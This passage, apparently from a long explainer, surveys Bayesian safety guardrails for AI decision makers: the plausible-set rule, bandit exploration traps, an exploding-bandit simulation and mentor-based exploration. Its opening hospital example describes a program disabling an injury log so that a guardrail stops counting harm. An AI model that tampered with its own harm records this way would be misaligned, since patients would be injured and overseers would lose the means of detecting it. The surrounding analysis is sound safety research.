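Bengio and colleagues apply the plausible set to a case where data cannot distinguish between two definitions of harm. Suppose a program controls a hospital's drug pumps, and staff record every injury in a log. The occurrence hypothesis defines harm as an injury to a patient, while the record hypothesis defines it as an injury recorded in the log. As long as the log is accurate, both hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the program observes, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

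Suppose the occurrence hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, the record hypothesis has a prior of 0.3, and the data have ruled out all others. The posteriors are then 0.25 and 0.75. The program proposes to disable the log and switch to a dangerous dosing schedule. Under the occurrence hypothesis the probability of harm is 0.9, but under the record hypothesis it is zero, because the log will stay empty. MAP gives an estimate of zero and the posterior average gives 0.225. The plausible-set rule gives 0.9 for any α up to 0.25.

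With a small enough α, both hypotheses are likely to stay in the set for as long as the log works. For the priors of 0.1 and 0.3, setting α = 0.005 means there is at most a 5 per cent chance that either hypothesis leaves the set before the log fails. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a system could use this to avoid a first act of tampering with the log, provided that tampering counts as harm under the occurrence hypothesis. If only injuries count, the guardrail would allow the program to disable the log as a separate step, because that step injures nobody.

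The protection ends once the log fails. From then on, the observations come from the faulty recording process, and the record hypothesis predicts them better. Suppose a patient is clearly injured but the log stays empty, and this has a probability of 0.001 under the occurrence hypothesis and 1 under the record hypothesis. The odds against the occurrence hypothesis rise from 3:1 to 3,000:1, and its posterior falls to about 0.0003. At α = 0.005, the set then contains only the record hypothesis, and the guardrail allows any harm that the log will miss. The guardrail checks only the program's actions, so it cannot prevent this if the log breaks down by itself. Repairing the log doesn't return the occurrence hypothesis to the set, because accurate entries fit both hypotheses equally well and leave the odds unchanged.

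## When the decision maker's actions determine what it learns

A clinic that chooses between two treatments for each new patient faces a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each treatment is an arm, and giving it to a patient is a pull. The clinic sees the outcome of the arm it pulls but not what the other arm would have done. It uses its posterior to choose an arm, the choice determines which outcome it observes, and that outcome changes the posterior before the next choice.

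Simple averages of a record collected in this way are biased, because the clinic's own beliefs determined what went into it, but the posterior does not have this problem. To see how an average becomes biased, suppose a drug cures half of all patients, and a doctor gives it to a second patient only if the first recovers. The cure rate in the doctor's record is 0 with probability 0.5, and 0.5 or 1 with probability 0.25 each, so its expected value is 0.375 rather than 0.5.

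### Why Bayes' rule needs no correction

Write aᵢ for the i-th action, rᵢ for its outcome and Dᵢ₋₁ for the record before it. Let π(aᵢ | Dᵢ₋₁) be the probability that the decision maker chooses aᵢ given that record. The probability of the whole record under a hypothesis h is

P(Dₜ | h) = Π π(aᵢ | Dᵢ₋₁) · P(rᵢ | aᵢ, Dᵢ₋₁, h)

The factors π don't contain h, so they are the same in the numerator of Bayes' rule and in every term of the denominator, and they cancel. For example, if a doctor treats two patients and only the first recovers, these outcomes have the same effect on the posterior whether the doctor planned to treat both or decided to treat the second after seeing the first recover.

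For this reason, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, define the likelihood of a model without reference to the algorithm that chose the actions. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same equivalence when they apply their results for dependent data to a bandit. The posterior floor of Proposition 4.2 therefore holds however the actions are chosen, even by a rule designed to keep the posterior of the truth as low as possible.

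The cancellation fails if the choices depend on information about the truth that is missing from the record. Suppose an analyst studies the files of a doctor who has read a confidential safety report. The doctor gives the drug to half of all patients if it is harmless but to only a tenth if it is dangerous. The odds that the drug is dangerous therefore rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 with each patient who doesn't get it. An analyst who cancels the choice probabilities ignores this evidence. The cancellation remains valid for a decision maker who chooses using only the record and perhaps a random number generator.

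The choice of actions affects which hypotheses the data can test. In a bandit, pulling an arm raises the log odds of the true hypothesis against a rival, on average, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions for that arm. If both hypotheses make the same prediction for that arm, the log odds don't change, as happened at the clinic that gave only the standard drug.

### A better arm that nobody tries

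Suppose arms A and B each give a reward of 1 or 0, and the decision maker knows that A gives 1 with probability 0.5. B gives 1 with probability 0.7 under one hypothesis, which has a prior of 0.4, and with probability 0.3 under another, which has a prior of 0.6. B's expected reward is 0.3 under the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46 under the posterior average. Both values are below 0.5, so the decision maker chooses A under either rule. Since A's outcomes are equally probable under both hypotheses, the posterior never changes from 0.4 and 0.6.

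If B is the better arm, the decision maker loses an average of 0.2 per round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds. A single trial of B would lower the expected reward of that round by only 0.04. The trial succeeds with probability 0.46, and a success raises the estimate for B to about 0.543 and makes B the preferred arm. Averaged over success and failure, the expected gain is 0.02 in each later round, so the trial raises the total expected reward if more than two rounds remain after it. Neither rule accounts for this gain.

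A higher prior on the better hypothesis can delay the trap but does not rule it out. If that prior is 0.55, the estimated probability that B pays is 0.52, and the decision maker pulls B. If the first pull fails, the probability of the better hypothesis falls to 0.34 and the estimate for B to about 0.44, so the decision maker switches to A permanently. After early successes, it takes more failures to cause the switch, but the decision maker still switches as soon as failures outnumber successes. If B's true probability of paying is 0.7, the probability that this ever happens is 3/7, or about 0.43.

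### A dangerous arm that has not killed yet

In the second example, the decision maker does pull the uncertain arm, which gives a high reward. The prior assigns probability 0.9 to the arm being harmless and 0.1 to it having a 0.02 chance of causing a death on each pull. A death ends the process and reveals that the arm is dangerous.

If the arm is dangerous, the probability of surviving 100 pulls is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the arm kills with probability 0.87. A decision maker who survives has a posterior for danger of

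0.1 × 0.1326 / (0.1 × 0.1326 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0145

This posterior is correct. Of 1,000 such arms, 100 are dangerous, and the decision maker would survive 100 pulls on about 13 of those. It would also survive on all 900 harmless arms, so the probability that an arm is dangerous after 100 safe pulls is 13/913, or about 0.014. But a dangerous arm would kill most decision makers during the same 100 pulls that make the survivors more confident it is harmless. MAP puts the probability of harm at zero on every pull, while the posterior average falls from 0.002 to 0.0003.

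The figures are consistent with Proposition 4.2. For δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.005. The posterior first drops below this floor after 154 safe pulls. The probability of surviving that many pulls of a dangerous arm is about 0.045, just below the permitted 0.05.

The plausible-set rule with α = 0.0049 keeps the dangerous hypothesis in the set for the first 154 safe pulls and gives a harm probability of 0.02 for each pull. If the guardrail's threshold is 0.01, it refuses the first pull. Without any pulls the posterior never changes, so the guardrail refuses every later pull too, even though the arm is harmless nine times out of ten. If the threshold is 0.05, the guardrail allows every pull, and a dangerous arm kills within 100 pulls with probability 0.87, even though the estimate was correct for each pull. Bounding the probability of harm from each action therefore does not keep the total probability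 low over many actions. The decision maker can avoid this problem by treating a course of 100 pulls as one action, for which the plausible-set rule gives a harm probability of 0.87.

### Optimal policies that stop learning

Neither MAP nor the posterior average accounts for the value of information. Economists showed in the 1970s and 1980s that even a decision maker who does account for it, and plans every action with the future in mind, may never find the best arm.

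In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price, treating each possible price as an arm. The seller values future profits less than present ones and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted profit. Rothschild showed that this seller may never learn the true demand. According to *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012), the optimal policy always settles on a single arm after trying the others only finitely many times, and that arm may not be the best one.

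The example with arms A and B shows why. If each round counts less than about 0.61 times as much as the round before, the best policy is never to try B. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the best policy is to try B and give it up for good once its failures outnumber its successes. If B is the better arm, the probability of giving it up is again 0.43. Further trials of B would lower the expected reward now, and the discounted gain from correcting a mistake is too small to justify them.

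Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved a more general result for decision makers who discount the future. Under broad conditions, their beliefs converge to a limit. The optimal strategy leads to complete learning, meaning that the limit is concentrated on the truth, in some problems but not in others.

Learning can also stop while new data arrive. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) consider a seller who offers each successive customer a price p between 0.5 and 1.5. There are two possible demand models. Under the first, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p, and the best price is about 0.78. Under the second, the probability is 0.8 − 0.3p, and the best price is about 1.33. The seller always sets the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer, averaged over the posterior.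 Harrison and colleagues note that companies commonly use variants of this policy.

The two demand curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a sale a probability of 0.5, so sales at that price don't help the seller learn which model is true. The seller chooses this price when the posterior probability of the second model is exactly 2/3, and then keeps choosing it because the posterior no longer changes. The posterior can also approach 2/3 from other starting values, but it cannot cross 2/3 when both demand curves are straight lines, as they are here.

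This gives the probability of getting stuck. Suppose the second model has a prior of 0.5. If it is true, its posterior cannot pass 2/3 on the way to 1, so it must converge to 2/3. If the first model is true, the posterior of the second goes either to 0 or to 2/3. Write x for the probability that it goes to 2/3. Averaged over the prior, the expected posterior never changes, so

0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × x × 2/3 = 0.5

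and x = 0.5. The seller is thus certain to get stuck if the second model is true and gets stuck half the time if the first is true. At a price of 1 the seller loses about 6 per cent of the best possible revenue under the second model and about 8 per cent under the first. In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, the average loss after 500 customers was worth the ideal profit from about 27 of them, and it went on growing in proportion to the number of customers.

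With a different pair of demand curves, the same policy learned the truth exponentially fast, although it was not designed to. As the posterior changed, the best price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping 0.95, the only uninformative price. The total loss levelled off at about four customers' worth.

Harrison and colleagues also repair the policy for the straight-line case. Whenever the posterior comes close to the critical value, the seller charges a fixed experimental price instead. With well-chosen settings, the seller's total loss after 2,000 customers was about what four customers are worth. Experiments are easy to recommend here because a badly chosen price loses at most one sale.

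### When greedy rules succeed

A greedy rule always chooses the arm with the best current estimate. Researchers measure a rule's performance by its regret, which is the expected reward from always pulling the best arm minus the expected reward from the arms actually pulled. The average loss per round shrinks to zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but stays above zero if regret grows in proportion to that number.

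In the classic failure, a greedy rule pulls each of two arms once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average payoff. Suppose the arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, and otherwise pay 0. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the better arm pays 0 on its first pull and the worse arm pays 1. The worse arm's average can never fall to 0 after that, so the rule never pulls the better arm again.

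Slivkins and colleagues characterise exactly when this kind of failure is possible, for finite sets of hypotheses that include the true one. Their condition concerns decoys, which are false hypotheses that imply the wrong arm is best but correctly predict what that arm pays. Someone who acts on a decoy pulls that arm, sees the payoffs the decoy predicts and has no reason to switch. In the example with arms A and B, if B really pays 0.7, the hypothesis that it pays 0.3 is a decoy, because it implies that A is better and is correct about what A pays.

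If the truth has a decoy, a greedy rule has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's best arm forever, at least for some sets of initial data. The proof combines two independent events. In the first, the first samples from all the other arms happen to match the decoy's predictions. In the second, the average payoff of the decoy's best arm stays close to its true value from then on. Each event has positive probability, so both occur together with positive probability. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time, although the probability of getting stuck can be very small.

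If the truth has no decoy, regret grows only logarithmically. Suppose the payoff probabilities of two arms must add up to 1. A decision maker who finds that one arm pays off with probability 0.4 knows that the other pays off with probability 0.6, so it won't keep pulling the worse arm. Slivkins and colleagues stress that a greedy rule succeeds only because such problems are easy. Any algorithm would succeed if it stopped pulling an arm once it had established, with high confidence, both what the arm pays and that another arm is better.

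They prove a version of the theorem for a rule that acts on the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis when the priors are equal. This version requires that the probabilities any two hypotheses give to the same outcome differ by at most a fixed factor. The data may include observations other than the reward.

Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of several standard problems, including those in which similar arms, such as similar doses of a drug, must have similar payoffs. The main exceptions involve context. Suppose a clinic knows several characteristics of each patient, and the expected outcome of a treatment is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A greedy rule succeeds if the patients are varied enough, because the outcomes of any treatment policy then reveal all the weights. Decoys can still exist if the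 patients are too alike.

More initial data do not remove the problem in general. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed amount of initial exploration, there is a bandit on which a greedy rule's regret still grows in proportion to time. The proof relies on the chance that the best arm fails on every initial pull while a worse arm succeeds on every one. If each arm is pulled ten times and they succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, this chance is about six in a billion, though milder bad luck can also mislead the rule.

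Such small probabilities explain why greedy rules can do well in practice. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) points out that they suffer large losses only in the runs where they get stuck, whereas exploring rules lose some reward to experiments in every run. The greedy rule eventually loses more on average, but a decision maker with a limited number of rounds may never reach that point. This is less reassuring for safety, because the average over runs can be good even if a rare bad run is disastrous.

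A little exploration may not be enough either. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study a series of people who each make a few consecutive choices between two arms, or skip a turn. Each pull slightly reduces their reward. Everyone sees the full record of their predecessors and plans their own choices optimally, so they may try an uncertain arm early to exploit it later. But people stop exploring once it no longer benefits them personally. As a result, for any fixed number of choices per person, the group abandons the better arm after finitely many pulls with positive probability, and regret averaged over the prior grows in proportion to time.

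### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling avoids the trap with a small change to MAP. In each round, the decision maker draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. In the example with arms A and B, the hypothesis that favours B has posterior weight 0.4, so the decision maker pulls B in the first round with probability 0.4. Pulling A leaves the posterior unchanged, so the chance of trying B stays at 0.4 in each round until they first pull it. The probability of pulling only A for ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

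The posterior floor extends this argument to any finite set of hypotheses. For simplicity, suppose each hypothesis has a single best arm.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always keeps a posterior of at least δ · P(h*). Thompson sampling therefore pulls the truly best arm with at least this probability in every round, and so pulls it infinitely often.
2. Any rival that is wrong about the payoff of that arm faces endless evidence against it, and its posterior goes to zero. This includes every decoy.
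3. A remaining rival that prefers a different arm must overrate that arm, since it is right about the truly best arm and claims to know a better one. If its posterior did not go to zero, the decision maker would keep drawing it and pulling its favourite arm, and the outcomes would refute it.

Since δ can be as small as we like, the probability of choosing a wrong arm goes to zero in almost every run. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) attributes the experimentation to the sampling itself and studies how the method behaves when none of the hypotheses is true.

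In standard bandits, Thompson sampling also has guarantees on how fast it learns, of the same kind as the best regret rates for bandit algorithms. Banihashem and colleagues explain that, over T rounds, these best rates are proportional to log T divided by the gap between the two arms for a particular problem, and to roughly √T in the worst case.

These guarantees do not prevent harm. In the earlier example, an arm may be fatal, and here it also pays more than a safe alternative unless it is dangerous. Thompson sampling pulls this arm whenever it draws the harmless hypothesis, which happens with probability 0.9 in the first round and with a higher probability after each safe pull. If the arm is dangerous, the decision maker dies within 100 rounds with probability at least 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.02)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.84, compared with 0.87 under MAP.

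Low regret does not guarantee safety. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.01 per round, which would be a good result for a website that tests headlines, but it means a hundred deaths if each unit of regret is a death. Regret bounds also assume that the rounds continue after a mistake, so that better choices later can make up for it, whereas a fatal pull ends the rounds. Finally, the third step of the argument above works only because the decision maker keeps acting on false hypotheses until the outcomes refute them. If the false hypothesis is that an arm is safe, the outcome that refutes it may be the very harm that a safety guarantee should prevent.

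Bengio and colleagues therefore seek safety guarantees that do not rely on potentially harmful experiments, which is a separate question from how to learn through exploration. A guardrail on Thompson sampling can block the fatal arm, but if it always does so, the decision maker can learn about that arm only from another source, such as a mentor.

### Priors that stop exploration

Discounting explains why an optimal decision maker may give up on a good arm, but a patient one can also get stuck. Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.5 and arm B gives 0.7. Under a false "trap" hypothesis, A's rewards have the same distribution, but anyone who pulls B once never receives a reward again. The truth has a prior of 0.7 and the trap hypothesis has a prior of 0.3. The expected reward from trying B is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 per round, which is less than 0.5. This is the same in every round, so discounting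 makes no difference. The optimal policy is to pull A forever, and the posterior never changes.

In this example MAP would do better, because the true hypothesis is the most probable one and MAP would pull B at once. Thompson sampling would pull B in the first round with probability 0.7. But if the trap were real, both would probably lose everything.

The problem also affects the most general Bayesian agent that theorists have defined. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward. Its universal prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs on a chosen universal computer. Although AIXI is exactly defined, it cannot be computed exactly. Hutter had shown that it comes to predict the results of the actions it takes perfectly, with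 a small total number of errors.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this implies little about the quality of those actions. Acting on a universal prior does not produce enough exploration to correct the prior's bias, so the bias can last indefinitely. They give two examples of universal priors that make AIXI behave very badly. AIXI's measured intelligence also depends on the prior used to average its performance over environments. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under an unfavourable prior, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a favourable one. Leike and Hutter conclude that these findings undermine all existing optimality results for AIXI.

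In the trap example, the plausible-set rule keeps the trap hypothesis for any α up to 0.3, so a guardrail that counts the loss of all future reward as harm will reject B. Rejecting B is correct if the trap is real, but the record of A cannot show whether the trap is real.

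## The exploding-bandit experiment

A guardrail can allow dangerous actions or block safe ones, and the theorems limit only the first error. To compare the rules on both errors, Bengio and colleagues simulated a bandit that can explode. A program chooses arms for their rewards, and a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated risk is too high.

### Ten arms and a hidden vector

The bandit has ten arms, each with ten features that are either 0 or 1. The simulation draws the features at random and shows them to the program. It also draws a hidden vector of ten bits. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both its features and the hidden vector have a 1. Each pull gives a normally distributed reward with that mean and a variance of 1.

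The program starts with equal weights on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden vectors and updates the weights after every reward. A reward from one arm is also evidence about other arms with the same features. If a false vector predicts a mean that is off by 1 for the arm pulled, the log odds in favour of the truth rise by 0.5 nats on average. If the false vector differs from the truth only in features the arm lacks, the pull provides no evidence against it.

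The program chooses arms at random but favours those with a high expected reward under its posterior. It uses a Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 2, so an arm is about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as one whose expected reward is one point lower. Because earlier rewards affect later choices, the data are not i.i.d.

The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds E, the mean reward of the best arm. Rewards are normally distributed, so pulling the best arm causes an explosion with probability 0.5. The probability falls to 0.159 for an arm whose mean is one point lower, 0.023 for two points lower, and 0.0013 for three points lower. The program therefore favors the arms that are most likely to cause an explosion.

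An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. It ends early if the bandit explodes or if the guardrail refuses all ten arms.

### How the guardrails performed

Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with various values of the threshold C. One used the product rule, one the plausible-set rule and one the posterior average. The fourth, which they call the cheating guardrail, used the harm probability under the true hidden vector. It is a benchmark for what a guardrail could do with perfect knowledge.

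When C was small enough, neither the cheating guardrail nor the posterior average allowed any explosions. At larger values of C, the posterior average allowed slightly more explosions than the cheating guardrail and yielded somewhat less reward.

The results of the plausible-set rule depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the rule rarely refused an arm, and many episodes ended in an explosion before the program had earned much. With α close to 0, it refused almost every arm, so explosions were rare but the program earned little. Raising C did not help much, because the rule's estimates were usually far above the true harm probabilities. With intermediate values of α, the results resembled those of the posterior average. The product rule was about as cautious as the plausible-set rule with a low α.

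The first pull of an episode helps explain these differences. Suppose E is 4 and C is 0.1. At the start, a plausible set with a very low α contains all 1,024 hypotheses. The most pessimistic is that the hidden vector consists only of 1s, so that every feature adds to the reward. An arm with five 1s among its features, the average number, would then have a mean reward of 5 and explode with probability 0.84. The guardrail accepts only arms with at most two 1s, and 56 of the 1,024 possible feature lists qualify.

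The product rule gives the same estimates on the first pull. All the posteriors are equal, so the largest product belongs to the hypothesis with the highest harm probability. The posterior average gives the arm with five 1s an estimate of 0.16, which is still too high to accept, but it gives an arm with four 1s only 0.08, so it accepts 386 of the 1,024 possible feature lists.

Early refusals also slow down learning. Pulling an arm with two 1s can reveal at most two bits of the hidden vector. If the program can pull only that arm, no number of rewards will distinguish between the 256 hypotheses about the other eight bits. A guardrail based on the worst of these hypotheses will keep refusing most other arms.

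The product rule remains cautious even when the posteriors are no longer equal. A hypothesis that gives an arm a harm probability of 0.5 has a larger product than one that gives it 0.023, unless the first is at least 22 times less probable. The rule's i.i.d. guarantee does not apply in this experiment, but the rule still prevents many explosions by favoring pessimistic hypotheses. The one-off allergy test showed that favoring them does not prevent harm in every problem with dependent data.

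With α close to 1, the guardrail uses very few hypotheses. When all posteriors are equal, the plausible set contains ten hypotheses at α = 0.1 and only one at α = 0.9, and the program's tie-breaking order determines which ones. If the one hypothesis at α = 0.9 is that the hidden vector is all 0s, every arm appears to have a mean reward of 0, and the guardrail allows them all.

The average and the plausible-set rule probably give similar results at middling α because both refuse an arm when a single harmful hypothesis has enough posterior weight. If the threshold C is 0.1, a single hypothesis with a harm probability of 0.5 pushes the average above C once its posterior exceeds 0.2. At α = 0.2, the plausible set includes every hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.2, so the rule refuses the arm in these cases too.

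### Small risks over 25 pulls

At C = 0.1, the cheating guardrail still allowed a moderately high rate of explosions, even though it used the true hidden vector. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action had a harm probability of exactly 0.1, the probability of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93.

The actual risk is lower because the mean rewards are whole numbers. No arm has a true harm probability between 0.023 and 0.159, so at C = 0.1 the cheating guardrail allows only arms with a harm probability of at most 0.023 per pull. Over 25 pulls, the risk of harm is at most 1 − 0.977²⁵, or about 0.44.

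A made-up episode shows how the threshold affects both risk and reward. One arm has a mean reward of 4, three have 3, three have 2, two have 1 and one has 0, and the program knows these means from the start. The results in the table follow from the rules of the simulation and include the reward from the pull that causes the explosion.

| Threshold C of the cheating guardrail | Highest mean reward allowed | Probability of an explosion | Expected total reward |
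|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 4 | 0.99 | 14.8 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.90 | 23.3 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.32 | 32.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 | 18.9 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0 |

Without a guardrail, the program survives only about five pulls. At C = 0.1 it gets less reward per pull but lasts for about 21 pulls, which more than doubles its total reward. A stricter threshold makes it safer still but leaves only the low-reward arms. At the threshold with the highest reward in the table, the program is still destroyed in almost a third of episodes, so a designer who tuned C for reward would accept a high risk.

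To limit the total risk instead, a designer can divide it among the actions. If the probability of an explosion over 25 pulls must not exceed 0.05, a threshold of 0.05/25 = 0.002 per pull is low enough, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a guardrail that checks 1,000 actions a day for a year, dividing the same total gives a threshold of about 0.00000014 per action.

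The guardrail can also divide the risk by keeping a running sum of its estimates and refusing any action that would take the sum above a total budget R. Unlike a fixed threshold, this allows a few risky actions if the others are very safe. With the plausible-set rule, the total probability of harm is at most R + δ. The probability that the rule ever underestimates a risk is at most δ, and if it never does, the true risks add up to no more than R.

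However, overestimating risk is a bigger problem with a budget. If the rule estimates a risk of 0.01 for each action when the true risk is 0.0001, five actions use up a budget of 0.05, although their combined true risk is only 0.0005.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish between the two kinds of limit in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. One threshold determines whether the guardrail withholds a particular answer. The other sets the acceptable increase in the log odds of harm over the system's whole deployment, compared with a policy of never answering. For example, an increase in the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent raises the log odds by about 0.70. Designers have to set the second threshold by deciding how much risk to accept.

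### How often the estimate was high enough

In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the plausible-set rule's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The program chose each arm with equal probability for 10,000 episodes. There was no guardrail, and explosions did not end an episode, so the test also covered dangerous arms that a guardrail would have blocked.

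Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. This bound is about 0.90 for α = 0.0001 and 0.49 for α = 0.0005. When α is 1/1,024 (about 0.001) or more, the bound is zero or negative (−9.24 at α = 0.01), so the theorem guarantees nothing.

For large α, the observed frequency was far above the guaranteed one. One reason is that the guarantee depends on the true hypothesis staying in the set, but the estimate can also be high enough if the set contains a false hypothesis that predicts at least as much harm from the arm in question as the true one does.

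The overall frequency was high because of the safer arms, which it counts the same as dangerous ones. This hides a serious weakness in the estimate, which was usually too low for the most dangerous arm when α was large. That arm's true harm probability is always 0.5.

Hypotheses are less likely to underestimate the danger of safer arms. If an arm has a true mean of 0, no hypothesis can underestimate it. Now suppose the best arm has six 1s among its features and a true mean of 4. A hypothesis gives a high enough estimate only if at least four of those six features add to the reward under it. This is true of 22 in every 64 hypotheses, so a hypothesis picked at random underestimates the danger about two times in three. A guardrail depends most on how often hypotheses underestimate dangerous arms, since underestimating the risk of a very safe arm is unlikely to change the decision.

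In this simulation, the guarantee is informative only if α is below 1/1,024. At such values the plausible set initially contains all 1,024 hypotheses, so the guardrail starts out as cautious as it can be. At α = 0.1 the set initially contains only ten hypotheses, and any good results are empirical findings that the theorem does not explain.

### An unusually easy problem

With only 1,024 hypotheses, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly, which is impossible for most realistic sets of hypotheses. A co-author who presented the work of Bengio and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, called the experiments "toy experiments" and agreed that obtaining a reliable posterior is probably the hard part. The co-author said the aim was a safety case that involves proofs, rather than a formal proof of safety.

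The true hidden vector is also always among the hypotheses, and its prior is known to be 1/1,024. Outside a simulation, a designer would have to guess this prior and might omit the true hypothesis.

Harm is unusually simple here because it depends only on the reward, which the program observes. If two hidden vectors predict the same rewards, for example because they differ only in a feature that no arm has, they also give the same probability of an explosion. The experiment therefore does not test the case of the hospital log, where two hypotheses fit the same observations but make different predictions about harm.

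The simulation probably favours the posterior average because it draws a new hidden vector from the program's prior in each episode. Vectors for which the average underestimates harm are therefore mixed with others for which it overestimates harm. The plausible-set guarantee applies to each possible vector separately. Testing this advantage would require many episodes with the same hidden vector, especially one for which the average underestimates harm.

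The program also doesn't search for arms whose danger the guardrail underestimates. It prefers high rewards, and these happen to be dangerous.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment or a version with more hypotheses. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) addresses a related bandit problem in which a single action can do irreparable damage and the decision maker can abstain. It points out that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes every error is recoverable, and that when some errors are not, standard bandit algorithms may cause irreparable damage by exploring aggressively.

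## Learning more without causing harm

In the exploding-bandit experiment, the most cautious guardrails blocked almost every arm. When a guardrail blocks an action, it also prevents the observations that could show the action is harmless.

Suppose a clinic has a well-tested standard drug and a new one. Under the harmless hypothesis (prior 0.95), the new drug kills nobody. Under the alarmist hypothesis (prior 0.05), it kills 30 per cent of patients. The plausible-set rule with α = 0.002 keeps both hypotheses and gives the new drug a harm probability of 0.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 blocks it. Patients then take only the standard drug. Because both hypotheses make the same predictions about that drug, the posteriors never change however many patients take it, as in the earlier clinic example.

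If ten patients took the new drug and all survived, the posterior probability of the alarmist hypothesis would fall to about 0.0015. The hypothesis would leave the plausible set, and the guardrail would allow the drug from then on. But if the alarmist hypothesis is true, the probability that at least one of the ten patients dies is 0.97.

Over-caution is the first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list. They note that some simple hypotheses may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could be a remedy. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism, a form of over-caution, did more harm than good.

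### What full exploration costs

At the other extreme, a decision maker could explore enough to guarantee that it eventually acts as well as possible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that under broad conditions such a decision maker will be destroyed or incapacitated.

Their theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment (one that a computer program can simulate), such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position. A weaker definition requires only that the shortfall, averaged over time, approaches zero. This is a modest goal because the comparison starts from the agent's present position. An agent stuck in a trap where all rewards are zero counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

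The words "every computable environment" make it a dangerous goal, as the proof shows:

1. Pick any behaviour, such as jumping off a cliff. Suppose the agent tries it exactly n − 1 times and then never again, although opportunities keep arising.
2. Some computable environment matches the true one until the n-th attempt and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent would observe exactly the same things in that environment, so it would never make the n-th attempt there either. It would miss the maximum reward at every opportunity, which an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do.
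4. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore tries the behaviour infinitely often.
5. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the probability of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. With ε = 0.01, the agent survives 500 attempts with a probability of less than 0.7 per cent.

The third step also needs the paper's "No Heaven" premise, that the true environment does not offer close to the maximum reward forever. Without this premise, an agent could already have such reward and would then miss nothing by staying off the cliff.

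The full theorem covers any event, not only the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that recognisable opportunities to cause it with some fixed probability eventually stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before its destruction became impossible. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers events whose opportunities arise in a positive fraction of all time steps.

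The result depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible. With a finite set of hypotheses, a finite number of trials can rule out every hypothesis in which there is a reward at the bottom of the cliff. The theorem also doesn't apply to a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward but stops exploring, as AIXI can, because such an agent is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues think that stopping seems reasonable, given what exploration leads to. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it, even though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

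### Asking a mentor

Caution alone cannot always prevent a fatal mistake. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 in every round, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the effects are swapped. The worlds look the same until the agent acts, so whatever rule it follows, its first action is fatal with probability at least one half in at least one of them.

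The agent can watch a mentor, somebody who knows the world, take an action first and then copy it. At any step the agent may defer to the mentor, who chooses the action while the agent observes the result. In the clinic, a mentor with good reason to trust the new drug could give it to ten patients, and the guardrail would then allow it.

Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that explores only by deferring to a mentor. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's next actions. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its posterior. Because the priors have finite entropy, Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of deferring goes to zero. Its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

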